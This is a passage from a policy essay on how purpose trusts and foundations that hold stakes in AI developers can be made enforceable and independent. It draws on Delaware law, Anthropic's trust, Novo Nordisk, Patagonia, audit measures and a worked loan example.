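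For other purpose trusts, Delaware fills the gap with an enforcer. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and also covers older trusts, sets out the role. The trust deed can appoint an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if the deed doesn't or if the last enforcer can no longer serve. Enforcers must act in the interest of the trust unless the deed relieves them of that duty.

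Few other people have standing, the right to bring a case. Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, the person or company that set up the trust can sue to enforce it and can name others to do so. Somebody with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but the deed can take away that right or give one person the exclusive right to sue. A citizen who simply wants AI to go well has no standing, and it's unclear whether a worker who lost a job to AI would.

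If trustees have discretion over payments, even a named beneficiary has "a mere expectancy, not a property right" under Delaware law and cannot compel them to pay. A deed that fixes each beneficiary's portion by formula, as the South African codes require, gives beneficiaries an enforceable claim.

Anthropic's trust shows why the choice of enforcer matters. Its lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Both would have good reason to sue trustees who went too far but little reason to sue trustees who did nothing, which is the failure the public should worry about. The agreement may have changed since then. Anyone checking such a trust should look for an enforcer whose only interest is the trust's purpose.

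Delaware allows people to change a purpose trust by written agreement, without a judge, but every serving enforcer must consent or state in writing that she doesn't object. If the company chose the trustees and a friendly sole enforcer, they could quietly rewrite the deed together. Appointing two enforcers from different organizations, such as a university and a consumer group, would make this much harder, because both would have to agree.

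### Trustees, lawyers and money

The company usually chooses the first trustees. Trustees can then choose their successors, as Anthropic's do, which limits the company's influence but may keep the trust within one circle of acquaintances. Anthropic's trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. A mixed method, with outside bodies filling two of five seats, would probably work better.

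The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust chose one-year terms so that trustees would often have to justify themselves to their peers. But colleagues can drop an awkward trustee within months by not renewing her term. A single term of five or six years would protect her better, but it would also protect a lazy one. Whatever the term's length, only the enforcer or a court should be able to dismiss a trustee early, and only for a stated reason.

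A trust also needs a deadline for filling empty board seats. Anthropic's trust went about five months without filling one, and nothing suggests that anyone outside the trust could have made it act. A trust deed could let the enforcer make the appointment if the trust has not done so within 60 days.

Trustees also need information and money that the company can't withhold. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic's trustees could request whatever was reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company could refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the effort would be clearly unreasonable. Those exceptions are sensible, but the trust should also have its own money, so that it doesn't have to ask the company to pay for a lawyer when the two are in a dispute. Not For Private Gain likewise asked whether the board of OpenAI's nonprofit has its own counsel.

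An automatic budget would solve this cheaply. A budget set at 0.01% of revenue would have given the trust $1.7 million from Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, enough for a small staff and a law firm.

The trustees should publish the trust deed. Delaware has no public register of trust deeds, and a deed can restrict what beneficiaries may learn about their own interests. Publication should cover every amendment and any agreement that limits how the trustees vote, since harmful terms may be in a separate contract that the deed only refers to.

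### Denmark and Patagonia

Denmark has long used a version of this system. Foundations control several of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder gives up the assets for good, and the foundation has no owners or members who could take them back. A government agency, the Danish Business Authority, is the enforcer for foundations that own businesses. Changes to a foundation's charter need its approval, as does any extraordinary transaction that could threaten the foundation's purpose or survival. The agency can order investigations and remove board members, and auditors must report certain problems to it directly.

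The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk and controls about 77% of the votes through a holding company and a class of shares that its charter forbids it to sell. It easily passes the four questions because the charter binds it, it collects dividends on the same terms as other shareholders, it elects the board, and it awarded grants of roughly 10 billion Danish kroner (about $1.5 billion) in 2024.

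The Novo Nordisk Foundation has also used its power against the company's wishes. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's board wanted to renew its membership gradually, and the foundation wanted faster change. The chair and the six other independent directors announced they would leave, and shareholders met in November to elect replacements. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, already chaired the foundation.

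That shows the foundation's control is real, but not whether the foundation used it well. Investors with most of the shares had to accept the result, and the same man now led both boards. The Danish authority could do little about that, because it checks whether a foundation follows the law and its charter and does not intervene in business decisions.

Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, separated voting control from the right to profits in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental work. The company was worth about $3 billion, and the family expected it to pay out the profits it didn't reinvest, around $100 million a year. Holdfast had distributed more than $70 million by early 2024.

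The family openly announced that Holdfast owns a stake without control, so its lack of control doesn't make its ownership nominal. But its income depends on a board elected by the trust, which family members and their advisers guide. Outsiders can see from Holdfast's tax return what it received and gave away, but they can't tell whether it received all the profit Patagonia didn't need, because the company is private and doesn't publish full accounts.

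AI developers can copy Denmark's separation of a foundation from its founder more easily than they can copy its public supervisor. American attorneys general are the closest equivalent to that supervisor, but they mostly supervise charities, and Anthropic's fund and trust are not charities. Patagonia's model is easy to adopt because it needs no public supervisor, but for the same reason it leaves the public relying on the founder's family and friends.

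### Which measure catches which device

The table applies five measures to the devices described earlier, plus a profit formula like Paramount's and informal dependence on the company. "If listed" means the measure works only if somebody thought to ask about the device. The entries are judgements based on the standards and cases, because nobody appears to have tested the measures side by side.

| Device | Fixed list of checks (ISRS 4400) | Opinion (ISAE 3000) | Published instruments | Yearly report on holdings and payments | Independent enforcer with access |
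|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan from the issuer | If listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it shows debts | Yes |
| Missing votes | If listed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proxy held by someone else | If listed | Yes | Only with side agreements | No | Yes |
| Buy-back at cost | If listed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vetoes and limits on sale | If listed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, including actual refusals |
| Board that the issuer chooses | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, unless the issuer chose the enforcer |
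| Later dilution | If listed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Formula that yields no profit | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Informal dependence | No | Rarely | No | Partly | Partly |

Publishing the instruments should come first because it exposes most devices and costs almost nothing. It does not expose a secret side agreement, which is the best reason to pay for an accountant's opinion as well. The opinion column applies only if the accountant saw every document and questioned what she read, which the trustee in the Constellis case did not do thoroughly enough. No measure reliably detects informal dependence.

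### The stake bought on credit, checked

The hypothetical trust in the earlier example bought its 10% stake with a $10 billion loan from the company at 8% interest. In one version, the company could also buy the shares back at cost.

With full access, the checker would find both terms when she collected the instruments. Without it, she could start from the fact that the trust had no money, so the company's cash flow statement would show no payment for $10 billion of new shares. Under American accounting rules, a company generally deducts a loan of this kind from its equity instead of counting it as an asset, so she should look for the loan in the equity section of the balance sheet.

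She would then model three outcomes after five years, when the trust owes $14.7 billion.

| Value of the company | Ordinary 10% stake | With the loan | With the loan and buy-back at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $140 billion | $14 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $35.3 billion | Nothing |

With the loan alone, the pass-through is zero until the company is worth $147 billion, and it reaches 71% at $500 billion. The company should therefore have described the stake as a right to share in growth above 8% a year. With the buy-back right, the pass-through is zero in every outcome, so the ownership is nominal regardless of what the register shows.

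An auditor would need only an afternoon to trace the money, since the company never received cash and the trust never paid any out. The trustees' voting record might still make them look independent, because neither the loan nor the buy-back right stops them from voting against the board.

A fixed list of procedures would have revealed the loan only if it included the procedure on agreements, and a company that chose its own list might omit that procedure. Publishing the loan agreement on the first day would have let any reader build the table above with simple arithmetic.

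### What the checks cost

The most common objection to disclosure is confidentiality, and it is partly fair. A warrant contract may reveal a valuation method, and a log of safety disputes may describe a dangerous model. A company can redact such details and still publish the terms that govern money, votes, sale and amendment. The accountant and the enforcer can read the full versions. The accountant can then confirm that the redacted passages don't affect the holder's rights, which is a narrow enough question for her to give an opinion on.

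Investors have a stronger complaint, because they bought shares on certain terms and a trust with its own lawyers could delay a merger or fundraising round the company needs. An enforcer might also sue to get attention. Disclosure before investors buy, as in Anthropic's prospectus, answers much of this. A deed can also set short deadlines for objections and make an enforcer who sues in bad faith pay the costs. Some delay will remain, but a trust needs some power to delay decisions if it is to have real control.

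The greater long-term danger is that the check becomes a formality and finds only procedural faults, as the Indonesian road audits mostly did. A company that faces the same procedures every year will learn to satisfy them. The client can keep the core procedures so that results can be compared across years, and choose two or three new ones after reading the last report. If the accountant finds no exceptions for several years, the client should ask a second firm to repeat the work.
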